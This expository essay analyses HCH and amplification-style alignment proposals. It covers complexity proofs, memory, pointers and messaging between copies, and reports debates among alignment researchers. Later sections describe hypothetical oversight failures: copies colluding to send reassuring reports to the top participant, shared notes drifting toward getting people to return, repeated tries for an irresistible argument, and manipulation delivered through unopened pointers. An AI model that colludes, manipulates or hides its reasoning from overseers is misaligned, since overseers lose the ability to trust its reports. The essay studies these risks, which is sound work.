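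2. For p:i, ask three questions about step i − 1: what the state and the symbol under the head were, what was one cell to the left, and what was one cell to the right. The table of rules then gives the new state and the head's movement. The symbol now under the head is one of the two neighbours, or the symbol just written if the head stayed put.
3. For p:i:j, ask for the state and the symbol under the head at step i − 1, and use the table to find how far the head moved. Call this h, which is −1, 0 or 1. The cell in question was j + h cells from the head's old position. If j + h is zero, it is the cell the machine has just written on, and the table gives the symbol. Otherwise nothing has changed it, so ask for the symbol j + h cells away at step i − 1.
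4. At step 0, answer directly that the machine is in its starting state and the tape is blank.

Suppose a machine writes a 1 and moves right at every step, and the participant is asked what is two cells to the left of the head after two steps. The participant finds that the head moved right in the second step, so the cell was one place to the left of the head before that step. It asks a copy what was one place to the left of the head after the first step. The copy finds that the head also moved right in the first step, so the cell is where the machine started. The machine wrote a 1 there, so the answer is 1.

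The messages stay short because large step numbers have few digits. A number in the millions has seven, and a number exponential in n has only polynomially many. The cell numbers stay short too, since the head moves at most one cell per step. The rest of the proof works forwards in time, showing that if every answer about step i − 1 is right, so is every answer about step i.

Yang and colleagues prove much the same thing for language models that call themselves, using separate questions for the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of a cell. They also prove an upper limit, which Hubinger did not. If each call has room for only L symbols and its own work takes at most exponential time, the whole system can solve only problems that take at most exponential time in L. This is because there are only exponentially many questions of length L, so a large enough computer could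 list them all in a table and fill in the answers. Together, the two results imply that a question-only tree with polynomial-time participants can solve exactly the problems in EXP. Pointers remove the limit, because a short message can then refer to a text of any length.

Yang and colleagues also have a proof that resembles playing a game, which is a more natural way for people to think than simulating a Turing machine. A participant receives a position and asks two copies whether each of two possible continuations wins. It answers "yes" if either continuation wins when its own side is to move, but only if both win when the opponent is to move. Every question contains a complete position, as in the PSPACE proof, but this proof reaches EXP because the tree branches. The participants waiting for replies collectively keep track of how far the search has got.

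A small model trained from scratch ran such a search on a four-by-four Go board. Each copy of the model received one position and returned only "Win" or "Lose". On 96.9% of 256 test positions, the search was legal and reached the right verdict. No step required more than 54 tokens (words or pieces of words) in view, whereas the same search written as one continuous text needed up to 16,356. A system can therefore search for a forced win using very short messages, at least on a tiny board.

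### What recomputation costs

Short messages come at a price, because the same questions keep coming up. Let A(i) be the largest number of questions that p:i can generate, counting itself, and let B(i) be the same for p:i:j. A question about the head leads to one earlier question about the head and two about its neighbours. A question about another cell leads to at most one of each. So

A(i) = 1 + A(i − 1) + 2B(i − 1),
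B(i) = 1 + A(i − 1) + B(i − 1),

with A(0) = B(0) = 1, because a copy asked about step 0 answers at once. For one step this gives A = 4 and B = 3, for two steps A = 11 and B = 8, and for three steps A = 28 and B = 20. Each further step multiplies the total by about 1 + √2, or roughly 2.4.

| Steps of the machine | Most questions without caching | Most different questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
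| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 5 | 168 | 36 |
| 10 | 13,859 | 121 |
| 20 | 93,222,357 | 441 |
| 100 | about 4 × 10³⁸ | 10,201 |

The right-hand column is much smaller because nearly all the questions are repeats. To find out what is under the head at step 10, the tree needs at most three cells from step 9, five from step 8, seven from step 7, and so on. These odd numbers add up to a square, so T steps involve at most (T + 1)² different questions. Caching, which means storing each answer and reusing it when the question repeats, reduces the work to about the square of the number of steps.

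Caching cannot change any answer, because a deterministic Hugh would give the same answer again. It also doesn't let participants communicate, provided they can't read the cached answers or tell whether a reply came from them. Iterated amplification should save work in a similar way, because a human who answers a question about step i can get the answers about step i − 1 from a model that has already learned them.

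Suppose an agent has a memory of a million symbols and runs for a million steps. If every question includes the whole memory, the tree needs only a million questions, but each is as long as several novels. If participants recompute the past instead, each question fits on one line, but without caching the number of questions could have more than 380,000 digits. Caching reduces the number to about a trillion. At a minute per question, that is 1.9 million years of work, somewhat less than the three million years in Christiano's tree with ten levels and ten queries per participant.

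That ten-level tree still couldn't run the agent by this method, because recomputation goes back only one step per level and so needs a million levels. A participant with a whole day could work through many steps alone, but if each did only one, a ten-level tree could reach back about ten steps, however wide it was.

The hardest problems in EXP take a number of steps that is exponential in the length of the question, so without caching, the number of questions is doubly exponential. Yang and colleagues find the same for their version, in which the work can grow up to fourfold with each step. They also note that storing answers would reduce the work to a single exponential. The theorem still holds because it limits the length of messages, not their number.

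### Can short messages rule out an agent?

Hubinger's proofs are about which problems a tree can solve. They don't mention agents, but we can infer something about agents from them because any agent that could run on a computer could run on a Turing machine. Short messages don't prevent a question-only tree from emulating an agent, but they make the emulation take a lot more computation. If the participants recompute the past, no single message contains the agent's state.

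If a tree carried an agent's memory in its questions, an inspector could open any question and find the whole memory, including what the agent had recorded about the world, what it was planning and what it was trying to achieve, though the notation might be hard to read. In a tree that recomputed the past, the inspector might find a question about the cell 307 places to the left of the head after step 48,212, and the answer "0". To learn what the agent was doing at that step, the inspector would have to gather the answers about many other cells from across the transcript, which contains only the answers that somebody asked for.

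Recomputation hides what the agent is doing at a given moment better than it hides what kind of agent it is. In Hubinger's construction, every question begins with p, and every participant knows the table of rules, so they can all inspect the agent's program. If the rules include a plain-English instruction to get people to come back, any copy of Hugh can read it. But reading the rules may not reveal much if they are thousands of lines about which symbol to write in which state.

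Hugh can also refuse to take part. The H in the proofs is a procedure that always follows its table, but Hugh is a person and may not want to fill in cells for a calculation whose purpose he can't see. Since all the copies are alike, they would all refuse the same question, and the emulation would stop. But if a calculation is split into small enough steps, Hugh can't tell whether it is harmless or harmful. A Hugh who answered only the questions he understood would be safer, but his tree might lose many of the abilities that the proofs establish. He could also refuse more easily if the questions carried the whole memory, because he would have more information.

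The proofs also assume that somebody has deliberately chosen a Turing machine and given every participant instructions for emulating it. A tree of Hughs advising a family about a house has no reason to start doing this. The proofs show only that an agent could run in the tree if something in the text led the participants to run one. When the top participant answers, everything in the tree except that answer is gone, so the agent can continue only if the answer contains its memory and somebody pastes that memory into a new question.

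People would also make mistakes. If a copy makes one mistake every 10,000 steps on average, a chain of 10,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of being free of mistakes. Asking the same question again won't catch a mistake if Hugh is deterministic, but rewording it might. Yang and colleagues point out that with separate contexts, a copy's faulty working disappears when it returns its answer, so only the answer can mislead other copies. A long emulation would still need some way to check answers, which would add more work.

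With a fixed limit on message length, the tree would eventually run out of ways to number the steps, because messages of at most b bits allow only about 2ᵇ different questions. But a limit of 100 bits already allows about 10³⁰ questions. A much lower limit would be a deliberate restriction on messages, and whether one could be useful is a separate question.

### What the proofs show about real systems

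The comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* contain a long argument about whether any of this applies to systems that people could build. Hubinger assumes that the human can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those solvable in polynomial time. He also assumes an optimal model, which has learned to match the human-with-assistance exactly on every possible question. A proposal "accesses" a class if some strategy for the human would make the optimal model answer every problem in the class correctly. The human need not be able to check the answers.

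Daniel Filan argued that results like these should worry people who rely on such proposals. He reasoned that we can't build the optimal models, because they would solve problems outside P and we can't build physical machines that do that. The existing safety arguments are about the optimal models, so they don't establish that the models we could actually train would be safe. His argument assumes that PSPACE is larger than P, which nearly everyone believes.

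Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter, thought Filan's argument took the mathematics too literally. In his view, P stands for whatever a human can do, and the proofs show by analogy how a method could turn a weak ability into a stronger one. Translated the same way, the argument's first premise becomes the claim that we can't build machines that solve problems humans can't, which is much less plausible. Filan replied that he had taken the post's statements about P literally, and that the assumption that humans could solve everything in P came from the post, not from him.

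Shah thought this assumption was plainly false of real people. He could solve any logic puzzle of a certain kind if it had fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is thought to lie outside P. But he could not multiply a trillion numbers together, which is in P. He wrote, "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits". Another commenter similarly pointed out that an ordinary laptop can run algorithms for problems outside P, and that these algorithms become impractical only as the inputs get larger.

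Hubinger said he had assumed what he needed to make the proofs work, and that it was reasonable to treat them as analogies that help us judge how powerful the proposals are in theory. He broadly agreed with Filan that arguments about the optimal model don't necessarily apply to real ones. He didn't think this necessarily counted against a proposal, but it meant people needed guarantees that would hold for suboptimal models.

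Filan seems right about what the proofs leave out. A trained model that is slightly wrong about many questions might fail at the first long chain, and we can't predict how from theorems about perfect models. Shah's point about resources matters more for emulated agents, and it makes the theorems less reassuring as well as less alarming. An agent could cause harm without solving an exponential-time problem. A planner that ran for a few thousand steps with a page of memory might be enough, and a question-only tree could run it with one page-long question per step, far below the limits in the proofs.

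Shah also found these proofs less convincing than the one for debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The proof for debate follows the way debaters would narrow down a disagreement, but he didn't expect a useful tree to simulate Turing machines. The game-playing proof by Yang and colleagues partly answers this objection, since a sensible Hugh might break a position into its possible continuations. It also makes it easier to imagine a tree that searches for winning moves because somebody asked it to, while the copies near the bottom see only a position and don't know what winning would mean for the people outside.

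## Pointers and persistent memory

To use a long text, a question-only tree must either copy it into every question or recompute parts of it when somebody needs them, and pointers make both unnecessary.

### Opening a pointer or passing it on

In Ought's version, a participant puts part of a message in square brackets, and the recipient sees a numbered label in place of that part. Hugh might write "Would anything in [the survey of the house] cost more than £5,000 to repair?" The copy who receives it sees "Would anything in #1 cost more than £5,000 to repair?" He can open #1 to read the text, or use #1 in his own question without opening it. Long texts come in pieces, each ending with a pointer to the next, so opening #1 might show him the first page and a label for the rest.

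With pointers, a tree can sort a list of a million items. Suppose the list arrives as pointers to its two halves, and each half divides in the same way down to single items. Hugh asks one copy to sort the left half and another to sort the right, and gets back pointers to two sorted lists. He then asks a copy to merge them, without having looked at any items himself. That copy opens each list just far enough to see its first item, takes the smaller one, and asks another copy to merge what is left. The sort takes fewer than 20 million comparisons, and nobody looks at more than two items at once.

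A participant who leaves a pointer closed will do the same thing whatever is behind it. Ought notes that this saves work, because a system that has stored one decision about an unopened list can reuse it for every other list. It also means that a closed text can't persuade or frighten Hugh, but he can't object to it either. If page 200 of the survey contains a passage designed to manipulate its reader, every copy of Hugh who passes the survey on unopened helps to deliver that passage.

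### How pointers let HCH run any program

In his proof for PSPACE, Hubinger copied a Turing machine's whole tape into each question, so the tape had to stay short. In the same post, he replaced the tape with pointers and showed that HCH could then solve every problem in the class R. R contains the yes-or-no problems for which some Turing machine always stops with the right answer, however much time and tape it needs.

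The method splits the tape at the machine's head. Each question contains the case to decide, the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and two pointers, one to the tape on the left and one to the tape on the right. Behind each pointer is a linked list that starts next to the head and runs outwards. Each item in the list holds one symbol and a pointer to the next item. A participant who receives such a question does the following:

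1. Look up the state and the symbol in the table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the new state and the head's movement. If the machine stops, answer "accept" or "reject".
2. If the head stays put, ask a copy about the new state and symbol with the same two pointers, and return the answer.
3. If the head moves right, make a new item from the symbol just written and the old left pointer. This item now begins the left-hand list. Open the right pointer to find the symbol that is now under the head and a pointer to the rest. If there is nothing behind it, the head has reached unused tape and the symbol is a blank. Ask a copy about the new arrangement, and return the answer.
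4. If the head moves left, do the same with the two sides exchanged.

Take a machine that adds one to a binary number, starting from the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, it runs like this:

| Step | Digit in view | Behind the left pointer | Behind the right pointer | What the participant does |
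|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, then 0, then 1 | Nothing | Writes 0, moves left |
| 2 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 0 | Writes 0, moves left |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0, then 0 | Writes 1, stops |

The tape now reads 1100, which is twelve in binary. Nobody opened the pointer to the leftmost 1. If a million more digits had come before it, the three participants would have seen and done the same things.

We can work backwards from the end, as in the PSPACE proof, to show that the method works for any machine that stops. If the machine never stops, nobody ever answers, so the method can't solve problems outside R, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will finish.

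Hubinger describes the lists as doubly linked, with each item pointing to both neighbours, and Ought suggests the same for its sketch of a Turing machine. Links that point away from the head are enough, and they work better when nobody can alter existing data. With links in both directions, replacing one item would mean replacing the neighbours that pointed to it, then their neighbours, and so on along the whole tape.

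Running a machine for ten steps now takes eleven short questions, one to set the machine up and ten to run it. An agent with a memory of a million symbols can run for a million steps on about a million one-line questions. At a minute per question, that is 1.9 years of work, compared with 1.9 million years by recomputation with caching.

With pointers, a single chain of participants can run any program, so the tree doesn't have to branch either. The visible messages don't have to get longer as the tape grows if each participant's labels start again from #1. Two participants may therefore see identical questions whose pointers lead to quite different tapes.

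### Three kinds of memory

The proof assumes that nobody changes the content a pointer refers to while somebody else is relying on it. Some proposals for giving HCH a memory violate this assumption, and people use "memory" for three different arrangements.

Within one question, participants can create data and pass pointers to it, but they can't change existing data. To correct a page of the survey, Hugh makes a new version of the survey that shares the other pages with the old one. Anyone with the old pointer still sees the old page. When the top participant answers, everything disappears except what the answer contains or points to.

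Ought prefers immutable data because it makes a participant's duty easy to state: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If participants could change data that others were using, they could affect distant parts of the tree without going through whoever asked them the question, and their duty would be less clear. Suppose the family's budget for a house is in a shared note. The copy looking into schools finds that the fees are high and lowers the budget from £400,000 to £350,000. The copy comparing houses then rejects the best one without knowing why the budget changed. With immutable data, the first copy could only have reported the fees to whoever asked him about schools, and that person would have decided what to tell the second copy.

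**Workspaces that others can edit.** In a modest version, a workspace has named slots, and the answer to a new sub-question overwrites the contents of one slot. Ought points out that one person who revises his notes remembers the versions he threw away, but a series of participants sees only the latest version. If one participant deletes a warning, later participants may not know that it ever existed, let alone why it was deleted.

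In Ought's more ambitious version, workspaces stay open after they have produced an answer, and each participant who visits one makes a single small improvement or passes. Changing an answer marks the parent's workspace as out of date, and rewriting a sub-question does the same to the workspace below, so effects can travel both up and down the tree. This is meant to make mistakes less harmful, since in an ordinary tree one careless participant can spoil the result and nobody can repair the work later. But each participant sees only one workspace, so an algorithm has to choose which one needs attention next.

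Memory can survive from one top-level question to the next without being mutable. Ought describes a system that holds a conversation with a user although all its data is immutable. Each top-level question includes a pointer to everything the system has observed so far. When the user replies, the system creates a new question with a pointer to the longer record and runs the whole computation again. One run can also write a summary of its state for the next. Conversely, a tree whose participants can freely edit one another's workspaces would keep no memory between top-level questions if its operators deleted the workspaces once the top participant had answered.

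### What each kind supplies to an agent

Each kind of memory supplies more of the five ingredients of agency. This table covers the case where the operators delete the editable workspaces after each top-level question.

| Ingredient | Immutable data | Editable workspaces | Memory between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored goal | Lasts while participants pass on a pointer to it, opened or not | Stays where it is until somebody removes it | Is still there for later users |
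| Model of the world | Hugh's knowledge, plus stored models too large for anyone to read whole | The same, with corrections by later participants | The same, with news of what happened outside |
| Choice by expected effects | Made by Hugh, or by a program that participants run | Can take account of effects elsewhere in the tree | Can take account of effects on later runs |
| Feedback | Calculated or imagined results only | How the rest of the tree responded to earlier edits | How people responded to earlier answers |
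| Route to the outside world | One final answer | One final answer | Every answer the system gives |

In a question-only tree, a participant who passes a goal on has to write it out, so he at least sees the words. With pointers, a long chain of participants can pass on a goal that none of them has read. Someone must eventually open the pointer for the goal to have any effect, but he might see only one line, such as an instruction to reply "yes" if the number behind #2 is larger than the number behind #3. He could sincerely deny having pursued whatever goal the comparison served.

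Pointers can also make the final answer much larger than it looks. If the answer points to a computer program and the user runs it, the program can act in the world even though neither the user nor the top participant has read any of it.

Immutable data can't show how well the plan is working. A run can include predictions of how a reader would react, but no evidence that those predictions were wrong. Editable workspaces provide feedback from inside the tree. Ought suggests giving each workspace a budget and allowing its parent to increase the budget later, which marks the workspace for more editing. If the reports in a workspace kept saying that a little more work would help, the workspace might keep receiving budget increases and further edits. Successive editors could learn which reports led to these increases, even though no copy of Hugh wants a large budget for its own sake. But a goal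 about people outside the tree, such as getting them to come back, requires a memory that records what they did.

### Notes for an unknown reader

Without shared memory, every message goes to a specific recipient, either the parent who asked the question or the copy who will answer the next one. A note in shared memory may reach someone working on a problem the writer did not anticipate.

Suppose a copy of Hugh has just advised a family that was about to buy the wrong house. He writes in the store, "People who rush into a move often regret it. Suggest that they come back with more questions first." Months later, another copy finds the note while advising a widow who has to move within a week. He can't ask what sort of case the writer had in mind, and the note sounds sensible to him because another copy of himself wrote it. In a tree without the store, this advice would have gone to a parent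 who knew the circumstances and could have ignored it.

The store may also contain a record of results, but only from families who came back. They said they were glad they had waited. The record leaves out families who lost a house by waiting, because they never returned. A third copy reads it and changes "often" to "almost always". Every edit is an honest attempt to help, but the advice is now adjusting to whatever makes people return. The notes could come to recommend different answers in different towns, depending on what brought people back in each, and the system would then pass the causal test for a goal that no participant had. Notes can also compete for readers, which raises further problems that belong with the spread of ideas.

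Hugh could also use the store deliberately. A copy who thinks something matters more than the question in front of him could leave instructions for the copies who answer later questions. This wouldn't be emergent agency, because the goal would be Hugh's own. But without the store, he could pursue it only through his answer and the questions he asks.

### Resetting the system after each question

If the operators erase everything once the top participant has answered, we can infer from the definition of HCH that a goal can carry over to the next question only through the person who asks it. When the second question arrives, the system is in the same condition as it was before the first. If Hugh is deterministic, the second question gets the same answer whether or not anybody asked the first, so the first run can affect the second answer only through the wording of the second question.

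The user might paste in part of the earlier answer, or the earlier answer might have changed what he wants to know. Instructions to come back on Friday and quote file 7714 would achieve nothing, since the file would no longer exist. The user would have to bring the information back himself, and he might forget, leave some of it out, or wonder what the system would use it for.

But a reset doesn't prevent a goal that Hugh would arrive at independently in every run. If his habits or instructions lead him to tell people to come back, he will do so each time, even with no memory of earlier runs. He could even count on help from later runs, since he can predict fairly well what other copies of himself would do.

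The reset also has to be complete. In Ought's scheme for conversations, software serves as the memory by putting the record of earlier exchanges into each new question, so the user can't leave anything out. Iterated amplification also carries information forward, because the model learns from the answers that earlier teams produced. Even if its operators deleted every workspace, the system's past answers would still influence its future ones. A cache of stored answers is harmless here if Hugh is deterministic, but not if later participants can improve it.

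### When participants don't understand what they are running

The participants who added one to 1011 didn't need to know they were doing arithmetic. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this ignorance is a serious problem for Christiano's whole approach. If a system is powerful because people act as parts of a machine they don't understand, their good character doesn't show that the machine is good.

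Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man in a room who speaks only English but produces Chinese by following rules for manipulating written symbols, and argued that no understanding of Chinese arises this way. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man inside doesn't. But the man is then "powerless to express their own taste in restaurant orders". If the room orders duck, we can't infer whether he likes duck.

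When Yudkowsky asked Christiano what the system would look like in practice, Christiano described people who each lived for a single day, passed around other people's phone numbers, and had no concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and recalled that Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives. The question was how any number of copies could invent it if each starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then disappears. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday picture that would explain it well enough for engineering, in the way that acceleration explains a second derivative. He could see the copies succeeding only by acting as "an immortal dog that's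 been trained to operate a Turing machine", with the machine running an AI. Letting them break the rules when they disapproved wouldn't help, since they couldn't tell whether the method was being used for good or evil.

Pointers don't remove this difficulty. Even if a participant can open every note in the system, he won't understand the notes on calculus if he knows only algebra and has a day to live.

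Yudkowsky also suggested that such a system, with enough participants, might in effect search for whatever won their approval. If the search became much cleverer than they were, he expected it to win their approval by manipulating them.

Christiano accepted most of this. He agreed that aligned participants can carry out unaligned optimisation, "and then we're back to square one". But he thought misalignment came from particular optimisation pressures, and he had never argued that a system must be aligned because its parts are. He wanted to start with weak agents that contained no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing any, and repeat. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure, he replied that removing it was the goal. The pressures he worried about included deliberate optimisation that participants might need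 to compete but not know how to align, selection among patterns that spread through the participants, and harmful goal-seeking that sometimes arises in a human's own behaviour.

Both men therefore agree that somebody has to show that the machine is safe, and that showing the people are good is not enough. But on Christiano's account, the participants don't all have to understand the whole, so long as no step introduces a search for something unwanted. This helps only if a tree can become very capable without such a search. Christiano identified that as the real disagreement, which he thought was about how far people can divide up intellectual work.

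One commenter on the post worried about turning people into "human transistors". He thought 100,000 scientists with a week each could plausibly match one scientist with a year, because a week is long enough to learn what the others have found. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, or about 190 years of working time in total, could match one scientist with a week unless they acted as transistors. Christiano replied that people can divide knowledge as well as labour. For example, if a theory says that the world satisfies constraints A and B, one participant can be responsible for A and another for B. He thought that anything people could formalise could be distributed this way, and that intuition mainly helps them reach the same conclusions faster.

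This reply explains how a tree could use a theory that nobody in it understands, which is what worried Yudkowsky. Christiano acknowledged that people who manipulate a theory only formally may not be able to tell whether it merely makes predictions or contains an optimiser of its own. He hoped that other participants could examine the theory piece by piece, because an optimiser trying to subvert the system would have to reason about how to do so, and they might be able to understand that reasoning.

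In *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu makes a comparison with ants that closely fits Yudkowsky's description, since the knowledge would be in the shared memory and not in any one participant. Zhu also lists as an open problem whether people can safely divide up every important task "without effectively implementing an aligned AGI built out of human transistors". AGI here means artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

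The FAQ gives a more ordinary example of how good participants can produce a bad result. An operator wants YouTube to earn more money. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views, and another, which doesn't know what that target is for, pursues it by counting every view three times. The example shows how a goal can become separated from its purpose when one group sets it and another carries it out. It isn't emergent agency, because somebody asked for more views.

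Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that companies do things no employee could do alone, yet are usually only moderately misaligned. He thought this was because their executives understand the whole fairly well, even if they don't know the details. A tree could work the same way if the Hugh at the top understood the plan and each copy below understood his own part of it. In the proof for R, by contrast, the top participant starts the machine and sees nothing more until the verdict comes back.

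Christiano expected experiments to settle some of this. He thought there was a good chance that people could learn to divide a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting as transistors, and was optimistic that good demonstrations would appear within one or two years. Asked two years later whether they had, he replied, "I think not." The work had gone into easier questions about physics, where he saw reasonable progress, though much slower than he had hoped.

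## Messages between participants

When a pointer leads to a participant instead of a text, the copy of Hugh who worked out the cost of moving can later explain or correct his figure, or answer a question from someone he has never dealt with.

### Writing to a participant

Ought separates creating a participant from asking him a question. The command "instantiate" returns a label, @1, for a copy of Hugh who hasn't received any messages. Suppose Hugh asks @1 what a second car would cost each year. He gets the reply "about £3,000" and a new label, @2, for the copy as he is after this exchange. If Hugh then asks @2 whether the figure includes insurance, he gets another reply and a third label, @3.

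Hugh can also go back to @2 and ask what an electric car would cost. The copy who answers remembers working out the £3,000, but as far as he knows nobody has mentioned insurance. After this reply he gets the label @4, so the conversation now has two branches. Messages can contain labels too. In one of Ought's examples, a participant asks another to have two others debate a question and to return a list of their arguments.

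These rules limit how much participants can influence one another. Suppose the copy looking into schools gets a label for the copy working on costs and convinces him that he has underestimated the school fees. This creates a new version of the cost copy, and only the schools copy has the new version's label. The earlier version still gives Hugh the same report. The schools copy can include the new label in his own answer, but Hugh decides whether to use it.

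If each participant instead has one continuing state and can contact anyone, like colleagues in an office, a message changes the recipient's state for everyone who deals with that recipient. The schools copy can message the cost copy and alter its report while Hugh is waiting for it, and Hugh won't know unless one of them tells him. The cost copy's memory is then something like the shared note of the family's budget.

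Software for running AI agents now offers both arrangements. In the documentation for its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic contrasts subagents, which return a result to whoever called them, with agent teams, whose members message each other directly. But subagents can also message each other if Claude named them when it started them. Anthropic also describes a "forked" subagent, which inherits the whole conversation instead of starting fresh, much as @3 and @4 inherit what @2 remembers.

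### Imitating a conversation

A question-only tree can imitate a conversation by asking a fresh copy of Hugh each time and attaching the whole record so far. For example, Hugh might write, "You were asked what a second car would cost each year and replied that it would be about £3,000. Does that include insurance?" If Hugh is deterministic and the record contains everything that matters, the fresh copy gives the same reply as the original would. Every later reply also matches, because the record remains the same as it would have been in a real conversation.

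The fresh copies have more to read. In round k, a copy has to read k messages from Hugh, so a conversation of n rounds requires reading

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

messages. For ten rounds this is 55 messages, while a participant who remembered the conversation would read only 10. The copies must also read their predecessors' replies, which brings the total to 100. A hundred rounds would require reading 5,050 messages from Hugh instead of 100. This is a modest price compared with recomputing a Turing machine's past, but eventually the record becomes too long for one copy to read in the time he has.

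People who talk to commercial language models are usually taking part in such an imitation. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and developers create a conversation by resending the earlier messages. A developer can instead give the label of an earlier response and continue from there, which looks more like writing to @2, but OpenAI still charges for all the earlier text in the chain.

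The imitation loses whatever the original participant thought but didn't write down. The copy who arrived at £3,000 may have suspected that one of the insurance quotes was too low, but a fresh copy sees only the figure. He could try to repeat the work, and if Hugh is deterministic, he would have the same suspicion again. But by the tenth round he would have to fit ten hours of thinking into one. Yudkowsky (2015) raised a similar doubt about a system that predicts a person's answers instead of asking him. The prediction might be wrong if the person would behave differently when "not actually familiar with the last 99 simulated questions".

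OpenAI's documentation describes a close parallel. Some OpenAI models reason before they reply, and developers who manage the conversation record themselves must send this reasoning back in encrypted form along with the visible reply. Otherwise, the model continues from its visible reply without the reasoning that led to it.

Ought accepts some of this loss. Nobody can save a real person's state of mind and resume from it several times, so different workers would answer successive messages to the same label. Ought relies on the written workspace to put them in roughly comparable states of mind. A version with human workers would therefore already be an imitation of conversation.

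Randomness causes another problem. Suppose Hugh asks a copy to think of a number from 1 to 100, then asks first whether it is above 50 and next whether it is even. A copy that thought of 63 would say yes, then no. In the imitation, a fresh copy answers the second question. If Hugh chooses at random, this copy may think of 78 and say yes. That answer fits the record, but the two answers are about different numbers. A deterministic Hugh would think of 63 each time, provided he chose it in the same way.

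Writing the number in the record would solve this, but then Hugh could read it. In a question-only tree, Hugh carries the copy's memory between rounds, so the copy can't keep a secret from him. The copy also can't be sure that the record is genuine, since Hugh could have altered it before passing it on. A continuing participant has a private memory, which can hold intentions as well as numbers. In the imitation, an intention can last from one round to the next only if somebody writes it down or each new copy forms it again.

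Inspecting continuing participants would therefore require more than reading their messages. Yu, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in current systems of AI agents, where an overseeing agent sees only transcripts and snapshots of the environment. Their alternative, Shepherd, is built on functional programming, which Ought also uses to keep old versions of participants unchanged.

### What conversation adds to an agent

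Conversation doesn't increase the range of problems that HCH can solve. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that strong HCH can run any program, using pointers to text but no conversation between participants. Conversation might still help a pattern in the tree pursue a goal, so it is worth checking what a question-only tree could do.

Suppose the copies working on cost, journey and schools exchange messages in rounds, and each reads everything that all three wrote in earlier rounds. Write M(i, t) for the message that copy i sends in round t. Then

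M(i, t) = H(copy i's question, all messages from rounds 1 to t − 1),

with H standing for what Hugh would write after reading them. A question-only tree can work this out backwards. To find out what the schools copy writes in round 10, a participant asks for each of the 27 earlier messages, and the copies who receive those questions ask for the messages before them. Each extra round multiplies the number of questions by four, so the message from round 10 takes 4⁹ = 262,144 questions. Only 28 of them are different, and with caching the tree needs to answer only those. If Hugh is deterministic and the relevant thoughts are in the messages, the tree can reproduce any conversation that somebody has specified in this way.

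Conversation therefore makes feedback within an exchange easier, but Hugh already gets feedback in a question-only tree, because he reads one answer before he asks the next question. With follow-up messages, the copy who answered also learns how Hugh reacted, and can explain himself differently or try another approach. A fresh copy who reads the record can do the same.

Persuasion works similarly, although conversation can make it much more effective. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had people in the UK rate their agreement with political statements before and after an AI tried to change their minds. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than a 200-word message by the same model, which made it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. The persuasive conversations lasted an average of seven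 turns and nine minutes, so people may have changed their minds partly because they heard more arguments, not only because the model adapted to them.

Copies of Hugh have less to gain from adapting to one another. They begin as the same man, so each already has a good idea of which arguments will convince the others. A persuader mostly learns from the conversation what the listener has found out since the two diverged.

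Ought's versions prevent participants from changing one another's reports, but they would also make it easier to search for an argument that Hugh can't resist. A participant could try an argument on @2, see it fail, and try a different one on @2, who wouldn't remember the first attempt. If each of 20 arguments had an independent 10% chance of working, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. A participant in a question-only tree could do the same by showing each argument to a fresh copy of Hugh. A participant who remembered the earlier attempts might get suspicious after the third.

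Participants can divide up work more easily when they can talk while they work. If one copy proves a useful lemma, he can tell the others directly, so they don't have to prove it again or wait for a parent to pass it on. The number of pairs who might talk grows quickly with the number of participants, reaching 190 for 20 participants. A parent who had to relay all their messages would have little time left to think, but he could leave the relaying to other copies.

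Follow-up messages can also make dividing the work less attractive. Instead of splitting a problem, Hugh could send one copy the message "carry on" a thousand times. With an hour for each message, that copy would think for a thousand hours and might understand the whole problem. This could improve the answer, but not every participant would then see only a small part of the problem for a short time, and any safety argument that relied on this would fail. A question-only chain of a thousand copies could come close to the same result, but only what the copies wrote in their notes would carry over.

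Conversation makes the most difference when it lets participants in different branches make agreements. Suppose the schools copy learns that the best school has one place left and will fill it this week. He tells the cost copy, and they agree to play down the drawbacks of moving so that the Hugh at the top will act quickly. The Hugh at the top receives two reassuring reports and doesn't know that their writers have spoken.

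A question-only tree could reproduce this conversation only if somebody above both copies asked what they would say to each other. Continuing participants can make the agreement without anyone above them arranging it or knowing about it. In Ought's scheme, the copies could also talk if one had the other's label, but the agreement would bind only the new version of the copy who received the message. His original version would still report honestly to his own parent.

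Copies of one man can sometimes act together without messages, since each can guess what the others will decide. But if only one of them has discovered a fact, such as the school's deadline, the others can't guess it.

The agreement about the school isn't emergent agency, because both copies would readily admit what they were trying to do. But if they told later colleagues only that "we keep these reports positive", the colleagues might follow the rule out of habit long after the school had filled its last place. If the colleagues then gradually changed the rule according to which reports got a quick decision, the reports might come to serve a goal that none of them had.

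### Contact with the outside world

Conversation with someone outside the tree is different because recomputation cannot replace it. The tree can predict that the seller of a house would accept £350,000, but only the seller can confirm it.

Ought lets participants consult sources like Wikipedia as often as they like, because such sources change little in the time it takes to solve a problem. A seller, however, can't forget a message he has received. Once Hugh has asked whether he would accept £340,000, the seller knows that Hugh might pay that much. If several copies of Hugh could write to the seller, two of them might make different offers on the same afternoon.

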